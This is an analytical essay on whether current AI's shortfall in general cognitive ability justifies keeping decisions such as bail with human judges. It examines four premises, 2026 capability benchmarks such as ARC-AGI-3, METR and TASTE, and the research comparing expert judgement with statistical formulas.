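# Does the cognitive inferiority of current AI justify keeping decisions with people?

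## The argument and what it assumes

Automated systems take part in many decisions that people used to make alone, such as whom to hire, whom to lend to and how long to imprison an offender. A common view holds that people should keep the important decisions because computers lack their general understanding. The opposing view is that general understanding matters only where it improves decisions, so the question is who decides better in each domain. Public opinion has tended to favor people. Lubars and Tan (2019), in *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do*, collected about a thousand survey responses on 100 tasks, from cleaning the house to medical diagnosis, and on average respondents did not want full automation for any of them. With about ten responses per task, the survey is better evidence of a general reluctance than of opinion about any one task, and it predates today's language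 models.

The decision to release a defendant before trial or hold him in jail shows how the two sides argue. Judges make this decision millions of times a year. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) uses it to test machine learning (programs that find patterns in past cases) because so much depends on predicting what the defendant would do if released. Suppose a 23-year-old man charged with burglary comes before a judge. He has missed two court dates, and a program that scores defendants on age, charge and record rates him a high risk. His sister tells the judge that he was in hospital on both days.

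A defender of the judge would point out that the program has no entry for hospital stays and does not understand why a stay would excuse an absence, whereas the judge sees this at once and can ask for the discharge papers. Chief Justice John Roberts made a similar case for human judges in his 2023 report on the US courts. He wrote that "a shaking hand" or a break in eye contact can matter a great deal (quoted in Bloomberg News, 2023).

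A defender of the program would ask how well judges do over thousands of defendants. What judges see and hear in court can mislead them, since a sister may be lying and a hand may shake from cold. The economist Ashesh Rambachan estimates that at least 20 percent of judges in New York City make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. *Assessing Automated Administration* (Coglianese and Lai, 2022) cites a claim by Kleinberg and colleagues that an algorithm could cut jailing by up to 42 percent with no change in crime. That figure is an estimate of what would happen if courts adopted the algorithm. It is hard to make because court records show what released defendants went on to do, but not what jailed defendants would have done if released.

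Both defenders may have a point. The judge can be right about this man while the program does better over the next thousand.

### Terms

An automated system is any program that produces a decision or a recommendation, from a scoring formula that a clerk could work out on paper to an agent built on a language model that can read a whole case file and act on it. Delegation means letting a system's output take effect without a person approving each case. Coglianese and Lai explain that a government office can use a system as one input to an official's decision, as a default that stands unless an official objects, or as the final decision, subject only to review in court. Using a system as a default is delegation even with an official at the screen, because the output takes effect if nobody does anything. A score that a judge weighs is advice, and a judge's decision to depart from the system's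 recommendation is an override.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court made a similar distinction in *State v. Loomis* (2016). It let sentencing judges consult COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk of reoffending, as long as the score did not determine the outcome.

Cognitive inferiority means falling short of people in abilities used across many tasks, such as learning, reasoning and knowing one's limits. Narrow superiority means making fewer or less serious errors than people on one defined type of decision. A program could be cognitively inferior to every judge in the country and still be narrowly superior to most of them at predicting who will miss a court date. General judgement is the ability to recognise what matters in an unfamiliar situation, draw on knowledge from outside the task and act on it. The judge who asks for the discharge papers is using general judgement, whether or not the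 philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith is right that judgement differs in kind from reckoning.

### The four premises

Written out in full, the argument for keeping a decision with people has four premises:

1. Current systems fall short of people in general cognitive ability.
2. The shortfall makes them worse at the decision in question.
3. People who keep the decision use the abilities that systems lack, and use them to good effect.
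4. The gain outweighs what is lost, and no division of the work between people and systems does better.

Premise 1 alone does not justify keeping decisions with people, though writers sometimes stop there. In *Rise of the Mindless Machines*, Plaue (2018), a working data scientist, argues that algorithms cannot emulate central features of human reasoning, such as a grasp of cause and effect, and that "that fact alone" should make people very cautious about letting them decide anything that takes more than crunching data. But a pocket calculator is cognitively inferior to a small child, and accountants still trust it over their own mental arithmetic, because the answer depends on nothing outside the sum.

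Plaue's examples point to what is missing. He is content to leave driving to statistical learning, since anyone can tell when a car has left the road, but he worries about choices such as hiring, where people have no obvious test of success. The philosopher Daniel Dennett came closer to a full argument in 2015, in a contribution to Edge's *The Singularity*. He warned of clueless machines "being ceded authority far beyond their competence". Competence depends on the task, so premise 2 needs checking for each type of decision. In the bail case, that premise depends on how often facts like the hospital stay come up and how much they change the odds that a defendant will return to court. If they come up in one hearing in five hundred, even complete ignorance of hospitals does little harm to the program's overall performance.

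Premise 3 is about how people use their abilities. A judge can ask about the hospital, but a tired judge with a long list of cases may not, and one who does ask may believe one defendant's sister and doubt another's because of their race. Coglianese and Lai collect evidence that criminal sentences vary systematically with the defendant's race and that decisions on disability benefits differ markedly from one official to the next. If judges mostly leave their general judgement unused, or use it badly, the program's shortfall is no reason to prefer them.

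Even a judge who uses it well may do too much harm elsewhere. Suppose that judges rescue fifty people like the man with the discharge papers but needlessly jail two hundred whom the program would have released. Then premise 4 fails, even though everything the judge's defender said about hospitals was true. Delay is also a harm. In early 2022, the US tax agency estimated that it still had as many as 35 million returns from the previous year to process, and it was trying to hire up to 10,000 people to process them, according to The Regulatory Review's *Digital Versus Human Algorithms* (2022).

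A court could also divide the decisions between the program and the judge. The program could immediately release the defendants with the lowest scores, and the judge would hear everyone else, so the man would still get his hearing. If this works better than having a judge decide every case, the argument supports keeping only some bail decisions with people.

The argument works only if all four premises are true. If one is false, the conclusion may still be true, but it needs a different argument. Accountability, dignity and the distribution of power are other reasons to want a person to decide, and they would still count if a system outperformed every judge, because they do not depend on cognitive ability.

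### Comparing systems with the people they would replace

In *Robophobia*, a law review article about what he considers a widespread bias against machine deciders, Woods argues that society should adopt systems wherever they do better than the people they would replace. He thinks critics keep asking whether a system has flaws and forget to compare it with the alternative. In 2018 Reuters reported that an Amazon recruiting program recommended men over women for engineering jobs, and Amazon stayed with human screeners. Woods observes that none of the coverage offered evidence that the program did worse than the screeners.

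Woods makes a similar argument about bail. In 2020, California voters rejected a plan to replace cash bail with risk assessments, after a campaign that attacked the assessments as racially biased. Cash bail stayed in place, though Woods cites a study that found no evidence that the money deters people from missing court. He also argues that judges can be as opaque as algorithms. Critics want algorithmic decisions to be explained, but judges regularly issue orders without reasons, and when they do give reasons, nobody can be sure those were the real ones.

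Coglianese and Lai (2022), in *Algorithm v. Algorithm*, reach a similar position from the study of government. They argue that public administration already runs on algorithms, in the sense that human brains and official procedures turn inputs into decisions by steps that are complex, opaque and prone to bias. Officials need to know which kind of algorithm works better for a given task. In a companion article, Coglianese and Lai add conditions that an agency must meet before it considers automation. It needs the money and staff to run the system, a goal precise enough to state mathematically, plenty of data on similar past cases, and new cases that resemble the old ones. A program that forecasts employment well in calm years may fail in a pandemic. Coglianese and Lai reply that people may fail then too, so the program only has to perform better than people do.

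Those conditions also imply that premise 2 is likely to be true when the goal is vague, the case is a one-off, or the world has changed since the data were collected. Coglianese and Lai are therefore closer to their critics than their papers' titles suggest. They overreach in one claim, that human limitations "almost singlehandedly" make the case for AI in government. Their evidence includes the *Challenger* disaster and the Bay of Pigs invasion, though they grant that AI might not have prevented either. A long list of human failings weakens premise 3, but it does not show that an AI system would have done better, which their own test requires.

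Coglianese extends the comparison to legal rights in *A Right to a Better Decision* (The Regulatory Review, 2024). He adopts the legal scholar Aziz Huq's idea that any right to a human decision must rest on some comparison between machine and human decision-making. That seems correct if people claim the right because human decisions are better, but a right claimed on grounds of dignity would need some other defence.

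### When people decide badly but systems decide differently

In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* (2024), Solove and Matsumi criticize what they call the "Awful Human Argument", the inference that since people decide badly, machines would decide better. They reply that machines decide differently, and that one cannot treat a machine's decision as the human one with the bias removed.

Part of the difference lies in what a system measures. Suppose a law school uses a program to pick applicants who will pass the bar exam and earn well. The program might do this with fewer errors than any admissions committee, but the target itself would be flawed, because it excludes students who would have struggled with the exam before passing and those who would have gone into politics or poorly paid public interest work. In sentencing, a program can estimate whether an offender will commit another crime,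 but how much that should lengthen the sentence is a moral question that prediction cannot settle. Prison itself also affects whether people reoffend, so the outcome the program predicts depends partly on the sentence.

They also worry about scale. A hundred biased officials will be biased in somewhat different ways and degrees, so a person turned down by one may be accepted by another, whereas a single program applies the same bias to everybody.

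The point about moral weight seems right, though it does not rule out delegation. A legislature could fix how much the risk of reoffending matters and leave the estimate to a program. Premise 4 requires that keeping the decision with people be better than divisions of labour like this one. Solove and Matsumi doubt that such a division would hold in practice, because the number draws attention away from whatever it omits. They cite an experiment in which the warnings about COMPAS that the Wisconsin court requires had no significant effect on participants' decisions. This result is a problem for the hope that people and systems together will decide well. It is also a problem for premise 3 if keeping the decision with people means, as it did in *Loomis*, that a judge decides with the score available.

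Their case has two limits. First, they confine it mainly to decisions about people and say they want high accuracy for landing a plane, so they and Woods may not disagree much about aircraft. Second, much of what they object to, such as reducing a life to numbers, describes a scoring formula better than a language model. A language model can take in the sister's testimony as text, though it may not give that testimony its proper weight.

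### "Not yet" and "never"

People who say that AI systems are not good enough to decide may mean that they are not good enough yet, or that they never could be. Roberts's report had elements of both. He wrote that machines cannot fully replace the key people in a courtroom and, as Bloomberg News reported, that human judges would be around "for a while". Solove and Matsumi likewise say that algorithms are not ready for the emotional and moral side of decisions about people and might never be.

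"Not yet" is a claim about present performance, like the reason that the AI company Anthropic gave for refusing to let its models run fully autonomous weapons. Better systems can make it untrue, so anyone who relies on it should be able to name the result that would change their mind. Woods goes further and would sometimes adopt a system that is still worse than people. He suggests that a self-driving car 20 percent worse than human drivers might deserve a place on the road if wide use would soon make it many times better. But the people who get hurt while the car improves may not be the people who benefit later. Woods himself cites the Tuskegee syphilis study to explain why groups that experimenters have mistreated might be wary of new machines. The case for adopting a worse system so that it can improve looks even weaker for bail, because a program can score every defendant while the judge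 keeps deciding. This builds up a record of the program's performance, though an incomplete one, without its scores sending anyone to jail.

Saying "never" requires a reason that would hold however much AI improved. Solove and Matsumi give one possible reason, that algorithms do not feel and that emotion, as the philosopher Martha Nussbaum holds, involves an awareness of what is valuable. That would be enough if deciding well about people requires feeling, which is hard to establish. They also remark that a prison sentence has no correct length, but this applies to any decider. If nobody can say which sentence is right, nobody can show that a program sentences worse or better than a judge, so both premise 2 and the case for automation lose their evidence.

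The importance of some decisions could also be a reason to reserve them permanently for people. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, compares AI systems with expert government agencies, to which legislatures delegate power partly because the agencies know more than they do. Congress's authority over these agencies does not depend on superior ability. Caputo thinks that relying on superior competence is often sensible, within limits and subject to review. But for a few matters, such as autonomous AI in the military, he thinks people may need to design the rules themselves or closely instruct the AI systems that design them.

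Only the "not yet" reading of the argument from cognitive inferiority can be tested with evidence, and that evidence quickly goes out of date. One of Plaue's mindless machines of 2018 was a statistical model that found a correlation between eating cheese and dying in tangled bedsheets, and so would advise its users to eat less cheese. Using premise 1 against a language model of late 2026 requires newer evidence.

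## How current systems compare with people across cognitive abilities

Premise 1 is that current systems fall short of people in general cognitive ability. Psychologists have long measured people's general ability by giving them many different kinds of test, and two research groups have recently proposed testing AI the same way.

### Scoring ten abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in the range and level of its mental abilities. It adapts tests designed for people to measure ten abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a leading model of human intelligence, and weights them equally in a total score. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5 scored 57 percent. The models did well where the tests drew on knowledge and worst at storing new information for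 the long term.

A total like this can hide a very uneven profile. Suppose one system scores 57 on all ten abilities, while another scores 95 on six of them and 0 on the other four, one of which is long-term memory. Both average 57. The second system may well beat the first, and most people too, at checking the figures in a tax return against the attached bank statements. But it would be useless for supervising an offender for three years and noticing when his behavior changes, because it remembers nothing from earlier meetings. The average is therefore almost no help in choosing a system for either job.

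Benchmark scores also do not establish that GPT-5 was twice as able as GPT-4. As Gregory Lewis argues in *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* (2026), a higher score is evidence that one model is better than another, but it does not measure how much better. A small gain on a test may go with a huge improvement in what a model can do, or with hardly any.

In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) propose scoring AI systems separately on ten faculties instead of giving them a single total. The faculties are perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and managing one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving, and social cognition. A system and a large, representative sample of adults who have finished secondary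 school would do the same tasks, and the system's score on each faculty would be the percentage of those people it outperforms. A system might, for example, outperform 95 percent of people at reasoning but only 10 percent at social cognition.

This is still only a plan, and the profiles that Burnell and colleagues print describe three imaginary systems. They report large gaps in the available tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Those gaps are a problem for both sides of the argument about delegation. People who want to keep decisions with judges and doctors often say machines lack self-knowledge and a feel for other people, and these are among the abilities researchers measure least well. Burnell and colleagues also caution that nobody has yet shown how a weakness in one faculty affects performance in real work, and that anyone who uses a system still needs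 to test it on the work it will do.

Hendrycks and colleagues have published scores only up to GPT-5, which OpenAI has since replaced several times. The evidence on models from late 2026 comes from tests of narrower abilities.

### ARC-AGI-3

One of these tests measures how well a player copes with something new. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, released it in March 2026 and described it in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). It consists of 135 small computer games. The player sees a grid of colored cells and can press a few keys or select a cell, but gets no instructions or stated goal. The player has to work out what each action does, what counts as winning and how to get there. The designers left out letters, numbers, recognizable pictures and conventions such as green for "go", so that knowledge from the internet would help little. Each game starts with an easy level, and later levels require the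 player to combine what they have learned.

The foundation recruited members of the public in San Francisco and paid them for a 90-minute session, plus five dollars for each game they solved. About ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them completed every level. Its statement that humans can solve 100 percent of the games is based on this rule and does not mean that a typical person can. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists the results for the 25 games that anyone can play online. All ten people who tried one game solved it, but only two of fourteen solved another. Across the 25 games, players succeeded in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42 percent, and these public games are easier than the private ones that the foundation uses to score AI models.

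The scoring rewards efficiency as well as success. If the human baseline for a level is *h* actions and the model needs *a* actions, the model earns (*h*/*a*)², up to a cap. A model that takes 20 actions where the baseline is 10 gets 25 percent, and one that takes 100 gets 1 percent. Squaring the ratio makes it hard to score well by trying everything until something works. The baseline was originally the second-best human player's action count on each level. ARC Prize changed it to the median player's count after finding that a single lucky run could set an unreasonable standard. The median includes only players who finished the level, so the baseline is still tougher than the performance of an average visitor to the testing center.

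When ARC-AGI-3 came out, the best models scored close to zero, with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 at 0.5 percent, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.4 percent, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at 0.2 percent and xAI's Grok 4.20 at 0.1 percent. At that time the test was strong evidence for premise 1, because it showed that machines almost completely lacked an ability that people have and that is central to general judgement, making sense of an unfamiliar situation.

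That lasted about six months, until OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard set-up and 99.9 percent with one that uses OpenAI's own features. With those features and the highest reasoning effort, it needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. Once a leading model has worked out the rules of a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do. The foundation had expected people to remain more efficient, because it thought that even a model able to solve the games would have to explore much more than a person.

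Astra's 99.9 percent run cost almost $19,000 for 55 games, or roughly $340 a game, while the foundation paid its human players about $13 per attempt.

### Why Astra has two scores

The two set-ups differ in what the model retains between moves. In the standard set-up, Astra loses its reasoning after each move and has to reconstruct it from the notes it has written. OpenAI's features preserve the model's internal reasoning between moves, in a form outsiders cannot read, and condense the record when it gets long.

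The set-up affected Astra's score more than reasoning effort did. With the standard set-up, the score fell from 62.7 percent at the highest reasoning effort to 17.5 percent at a low one. With OpenAI's features, it stayed above 96 percent at every level of effort, even with reasoning set to "none".

The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* presents the higher score as inflated. A harness is the software around a model that feeds it information and passes on its actions. The foundation had good reasons to be wary of harnesses. In an earlier trial, a harness that Duke University researchers had built around a few of the public games raised Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 percent on one game but left it at 0 on another. Much of the 97.1 percent score reflected the intelligence of the people who designed the harness.

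OpenAI's features are different because they help a model with any long task and contain nothing about these games. Human players also kept their memory between moves, so the standard set-up arguably handicaps the model. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing a system as a whole, including its built-in tools, as long as the people it is compared with can use the same tools. That seems right for questions of delegation, because a court or hospital would use the whole system. The higher score is therefore a better guide to the performance it would get. The lower score is more useful for comparing models from different companies under identical conditions.

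The foundation says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI, and its reasons apply to both scores. It defines AGI as a system that could acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person. The games cover a small part of that. Their rules never change, nothing happens by chance, and each has a definite way to win. A bail hearing has none of these features. The judge can't be sure whether the man with the missed court dates will return or whether his sister is telling the truth, and people disagree about what a good outcome would be. The games also deliberately exclude outside knowledge, but the judge who asks for discharge papers relies on knowing what hospitals do.

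Training on similar games may have improved the result. The foundation believes this happened with its two earlier tests. While solving a puzzle from one of them, Google's Gemini 3 used the test's numbering of colors, which nobody had given it. The foundation deliberately made ARC-AGI-3's private games unlike the public ones, which makes such preparation harder but does not rule it out.

Even so, Astra's result removes one popular defence of premise 1. As late as July 2026, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, listed truly new problems among the areas where people keep a decisive advantage, though they noted that the human lead was shrinking from one benchmark to the next. Their main evidence was ARC-AGI-2, an earlier test in the same series, on which the best models had scored under 5 percent in 2025. Anyone who now argues that AI cannot handle novelty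 needs to say what kind of novelty they mean and show a test that current models still fail.

### Success half the time

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), from the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, introduced a way to compare AI models with people by the length of the tasks the models can finish. METR's researchers timed skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, and then gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that it completes half the time. The model itself may need only minutes for a task that takes a person an hour.

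In March 2025, the best models had a time horizon of about an hour, measured by how long tasks take people. By November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimated horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The human times are hard to estimate when only a few people have tried each task and some of them gave up. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026), a blogger who writes as ErnestScribbler reran METR's analysis with this uncertainty included. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent, but a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, putting a 27-hour horizon anywhere between about 12 and 62 hours. The doubling time is therefore much more certain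 than the horizons themselves.

A long horizon does not make a system fit to work unsupervised, because the definition allows it to fail half the time. Requiring a higher success rate shortens the horizon. If a model with a horizon of *T* hours is equally likely to go wrong in every hour of a task, its chance of completing a task of *t* hours is (1/2)^(*t*/*T*). Under this assumption, a horizon of 27 hours at 50 percent success shrinks to just under 9 hours at 80 percent, and to about 23 minutes at 99 percent.

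Real models do not follow this formula exactly. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault, Griffiths and Escola, 2026) compared the two horizons of leading models and found that, since GPT-4, the 80 percent horizon has been about a fifth of the 50 percent horizon. If that still holds, a 50 percent horizon of 27 hours implies an 80 percent horizon of between 5 and 6 hours. The ratio has hardly changed even though the horizons grew 240-fold between GPT-4 and Anthropic's Mythos. In other words, models have become better at each step of a task, but the way errors build up over many steps has not changed much.

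People's success rate falls more slowly than models' as tasks get longer. Mineault and colleagues attribute this to abilities such as learning during the task and noticing that something has gone wrong. The slower decline suggests that people have an advantage in work with many steps where nobody checks the result until the end, though a model may fail less often than a tired expert on a short task.

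A 50 percent failure rate also matters less when someone can tell a success from a failure. A programmer with a reliable test for the finished code can let a model try five times and keep a version that passes. If the attempts are independent, at least one will succeed about 97 percent of the time. A court deciding whether to release a defendant cannot try the decision several times and keep the one that turns out best.

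### Tasks without an answer key

AI has advanced much faster on checkable tasks than on open-ended ones. Checkable tasks include writing mathematical proofs that a computer can verify and code that has to pass a test. Open-ended tasks, such as choosing a research question or designing a good school policy, have no quick and agreed way to judge how well they were done. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan called this difference a "growing chasm" in their November essay *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*.

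METR's latest results are similar. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) of the research group Epoch AI gave six models tasks from the group's own work. None met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees. The six included the two models that rank highest on Epoch's index of general capability, so even the top score on that index did not guarantee acceptable work at Epoch.

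Part of the explanation is how companies train their models. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, and the training process strengthens whatever led to good results. This works well when a computer can mark millions of attempts, but badly when an expert needs a week to assess one. The ARC Prize Foundation argued in April that models can automate a field if they have enough knowledge of it and it has an exact measure of correctness.

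Mineault and colleagues add that the data contain mostly the products of human thought and little of the thinking itself. A finished essay does not show the drafts its writer threw away, or why. They suspect this is why models are weaker at monitoring their own work, switching strategy and understanding other people. In one example, they asked leading models of late 2025 to build a web page for practising chess puzzles. The models wrote hundreds of lines of competent code but often filled the page with impossible positions, even though Claude Code, one of the tools tested, had already loaded a chess program that could have caught the mistake. A human programmer able to write that code would probably have checked the puzzles. Mineault and colleagues acknowledge that newer models may do so too.

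The most detailed evidence on judgement in open-ended work comes from AI safety research. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell a good research proposal from a poor one. Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in the field assessed 135 proposals written by a model. Each proposal received scores from 1 to 5 from four researchers, who then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test used only the 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart and felt strongly confident about. For each pair, a model had to pick the proposal that the researcher preferred.

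The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60 percent of the pairs. Most others did about as well as chance. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers who had not taken part in the same discussion would agree 77 percent of the time. With so few pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about ten points either way, so the test is better at showing a gap between models and researchers than at ranking the models. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap.

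Some of the models' errors came from dwelling on how well each proposal answered its particular question, which the instructions had told both researchers and models not to do. Fable 5 was right on 69 percent of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it got only about 4 of the other 18 right. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, the models they tested improved by 17 percentage points on those 18 pairs. Swapping the order of the two proposals could also change a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 points. These errors look more like biases than a complete lack of judgement, and better training or a better prompt might correct them.

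A more basic problem is that TASTE cannot show that people judge proposals better than models do. It measures agreement with researchers, who can agree and still be wrong, so when a model disagrees with them, the test cannot distinguish poor taste from an insight the researchers missed. Finding out who judges better would require carrying out both projects in each pair and seeing which one taught the field more. Before the researchers discussed the proposals, and before Baig and colleagues selected the clearest cases, two researchers shared a preference only 53 percent of the time. The 77 percent for people therefore comes from easy comparisons that they had already discussed, while the models had no such discussion.

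This difficulty affects every comparison on open-ended tasks. The METR staff who rejected the AI-designed tests were also using their own judgement as the standard. They may well have been right, since experts can often explain what is wrong with a bad proposal. But the evidence that people are ahead is weakest on the tasks where they claim the biggest lead, because nobody has known correct answers to check against. Training is weakest on those tasks for the same reason. Bail decisions fall between open-ended tasks and tasks with known answers, since courts learn the outcome only for the defendants they release.

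### What "inferior" can mean now

Psychologists can sum up a person's mental ability in one number with some success because human abilities tend to go together. Someone who reasons well usually also has a good vocabulary and a decent memory. Employers rely on this when they hire a person because of a degree in an unrelated subject. Abilities are much less closely linked in AI systems. When Baig and colleagues tested them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Opus 5 were among the leaders on general tests of AI agents, yet both scored near chance at predicting which research proposals experts would prefer. Whether such a system ranks above or below people therefore depends on the task.

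Premise 1 is still true in a more limited form. Leading systems fall short of people in some broad abilities, most clearly in retaining what they learn. A judge who finds out in March that the county hospital has stopped issuing discharge papers will still know it in June. As Burnell and colleagues note, many current systems learn only during training or within the material they are given, so someone has to store the new fact and supply it again. Leading systems are also likely to be weaker than people at keeping a long task on course without outside checks, and probably at judgement in open-ended work.

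A claim about how AI compares with people should specify the date, the system and the comparison group. ARC-AGI-3 compares models with members of the public who walked into a testing center, TASTE compares them with researchers in one small field, and Hendrycks and colleagues compare them with a well-educated adult. None of these comparisons is with the judges who decide bail. A system might beat the median adult at every faculty on DeepMind's list and still be worse than an experienced judge at questioning a witness. It might also beat the judge on duty despite trailing experts in several faculties.

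The question also covers systems much simpler than leading language models. The program that scores defendants on age, charge and record cannot read a letter, learn from a mistake or notice that a defendant is ill. It would score close to zero on any broad test of mental ability. Despite progress in language models, Premise 1 is as true of this program in 2026 as it was when Plaue wrote about mindless machines. Whether the program predicts missed court dates better than a judge is a separate question, and researchers have been comparing simple formulas with experts since long before language models existed.

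## Why systems outperform experts on many repeated predictions

Premise 2 is that this shortfall in general ability makes systems worse at the decision in question. Evidence against it goes back to 1954, when the psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, a review of studies in which trained professionals and statistical formulas predicted the same outcomes. A typical task was to predict professors' ratings of a graduate student from the student's test scores, grades and letters of recommendation. The formulas generally did better, although no one would say they understood the task.

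### Experts against formulas

Researchers compare two ways of combining information to make predictions. In clinical prediction, a person forms an overall judgement from the facts, perhaps after talking to colleagues. In mechanical prediction, a fixed rule turns the facts into a prediction, so the same facts always produce the same result. Grove and Meehl's *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* compares the two across 136 studies. Formulas were clearly more accurate in 64 studies, experts were clearly more accurate in 8, and the two did about equally well in the other 64. Experts therefore roughly matched or beat the formulas in slightly more than half of the studies.

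The typical advantage is modest. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, by Grove, Zald and colleagues, pooled the research in 2000 and found mechanical methods about 10 percent more accurate on average. In the median study, formulas were right 73 percent of the time and clinicians 68 percent, according to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, quoted on the blog Conversable Economist. That difference is small for one patient, but a clinic that used the formula for 10,000 patients would make about 500 fewer mistakes. Even when the two are equally accurate, the formula has an advantage because it costs almost nothing to run and a clinician's time is expensive.

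Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, looked for studies in which experts had beaten a formula that used the same recorded facts, and found none. Critics told him that the researchers had picked the wrong experts, or that experts would do better at predicting outcomes that were more important or further off. He replied that in 25 years the critics had identified neither better experts nor such outcomes.

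The studies gave experts and formulas the same recorded facts, which kept experts from using one of their main skills, finding out things that are not in the file. A judge who may not ask why a defendant missed his court dates, for example, won't learn that he was in the hospital. The studies are therefore strong evidence that people combine a given set of facts less well than a formula does, but much weaker evidence about what an expert can add by asking questions or by spotting a rare fact that overturns a prediction. In Meehl's best-known example, that fact is the broken leg of a man who was expected to go to the movies.

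### Why crude formulas do well

Dawes tested whether the formulas did well because statisticians had tuned them. The usual tuning method, regression, uses past cases to find the weight for each fact that best fits the known outcomes. Dawes instead put each fact on a common scale, by measuring how far it was above or below average, and added the facts with equal weights.

One test used 111 graduate students in psychology at the University of Oregon. Two formulas predicted how the faculty would later rate each student from their entrance test score, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of their college. Dawes measured accuracy by correlation, which is 0 when predictions have no linear relation to outcomes and 1 when they match perfectly. The formula with fitted weights reached 0.38 on students whose data had not been used to fit it. The equal-weight formula reached 0.48. The admissions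 committee's ratings reached 0.19, though only 23 of the students had usable ratings.

Dawes and his colleague Bernard Corrigan also tried random weights, requiring only that each fact count in the right direction, so that better grades always raised the prediction. For each study, they averaged the results of 10,000 such formulas. The table gives the correlations Dawes reports for four prediction tasks. The "copy" is a formula that imitates how a person weights the facts.

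| What people predicted | People | Copy of the person | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Students' grades (predictions by Illinois students) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Students' grades (predictions by Oregon students) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

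Even random weights beat the people in every row, because different weights produce very similar rankings as long as every fact counts in the right direction. Suppose one formula gives fact *X* twice the weight of fact *Y*, and another gives *Y* twice the weight of *X*. If the two facts are uncorrelated, the formulas' predictions still correlate at 0.80. If the facts correlate at 0.5, as test scores and grades might, the figure rises to 0.93. Someone who knows which facts matter, and whether each should raise or lower the prediction, can therefore come close to the best formula.

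Fitted weights can even do worse than equal ones, because in a small sample they partly reflect chance. Dawes suggests that regression may need as many as 15 or 20 past cases per fact before its weights are worth using, and the results in his own table are consistent with this. Fitted weights were clearly better for the psychiatric diagnoses, where the researchers had 861 patients and 11 facts about each. Equal weights did slightly better for the students' grades, where they had 90 students and 10 facts about each.

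Dawes's crudest formula predicts whether a couple is happy by subtracting how often they argue from how often they make love. Among 42 couples who kept records, 28 of the 30 happy ones made love more often than they argued, and all 12 unhappy ones argued more often. Harford (2026), in *The surprising power of simple predictions*, retells the story of a woman in that study who decided to divorce after looking at her own totals. Later studies also found that the difference was related to happiness, though one may have overstated the relationship because the couples rated their happiness after counting.

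People chose the facts that went into each of these formulas. Dawes thinks people are good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining it. In his best example, expert doctors examined tissue samples from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded a number of features and then rated how severe each case was. Their overall ratings had practically no relation to how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the features they had recorded did predict survival.

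This weakens premise 2, though general understanding is still useful. Someone had to know that missed court dates help predict whether a defendant will return and that shoe size does not. But a person can supply that knowledge once, when designing the formula, and the formula then applies it to every case.

### An equation for expert accuracy

Psychologists use the lens model to work out where an expert's errors come from. It treats both the expert's judgement and the real outcome as weighted sums of the same clues. In an early example described by the Brunswik Society (2025), ten clinical psychologists estimated the IQs of 78 patients from four features of the patients' answers to an inkblot test. The median correlation between these estimates and the patients' scores on a standard IQ test was 0.47.

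In its simplified form, the lens-model equation is:

accuracy = *G* × *Rₑ* × *Rₛ*

*G* measures how well the expert's weights match the weights that best predict the outcome. *Rₑ* measures how predictable the outcome is from the cues, so it doesn't depend on the expert. *Rₛ* measures how consistently the expert applies their weights from case to case.

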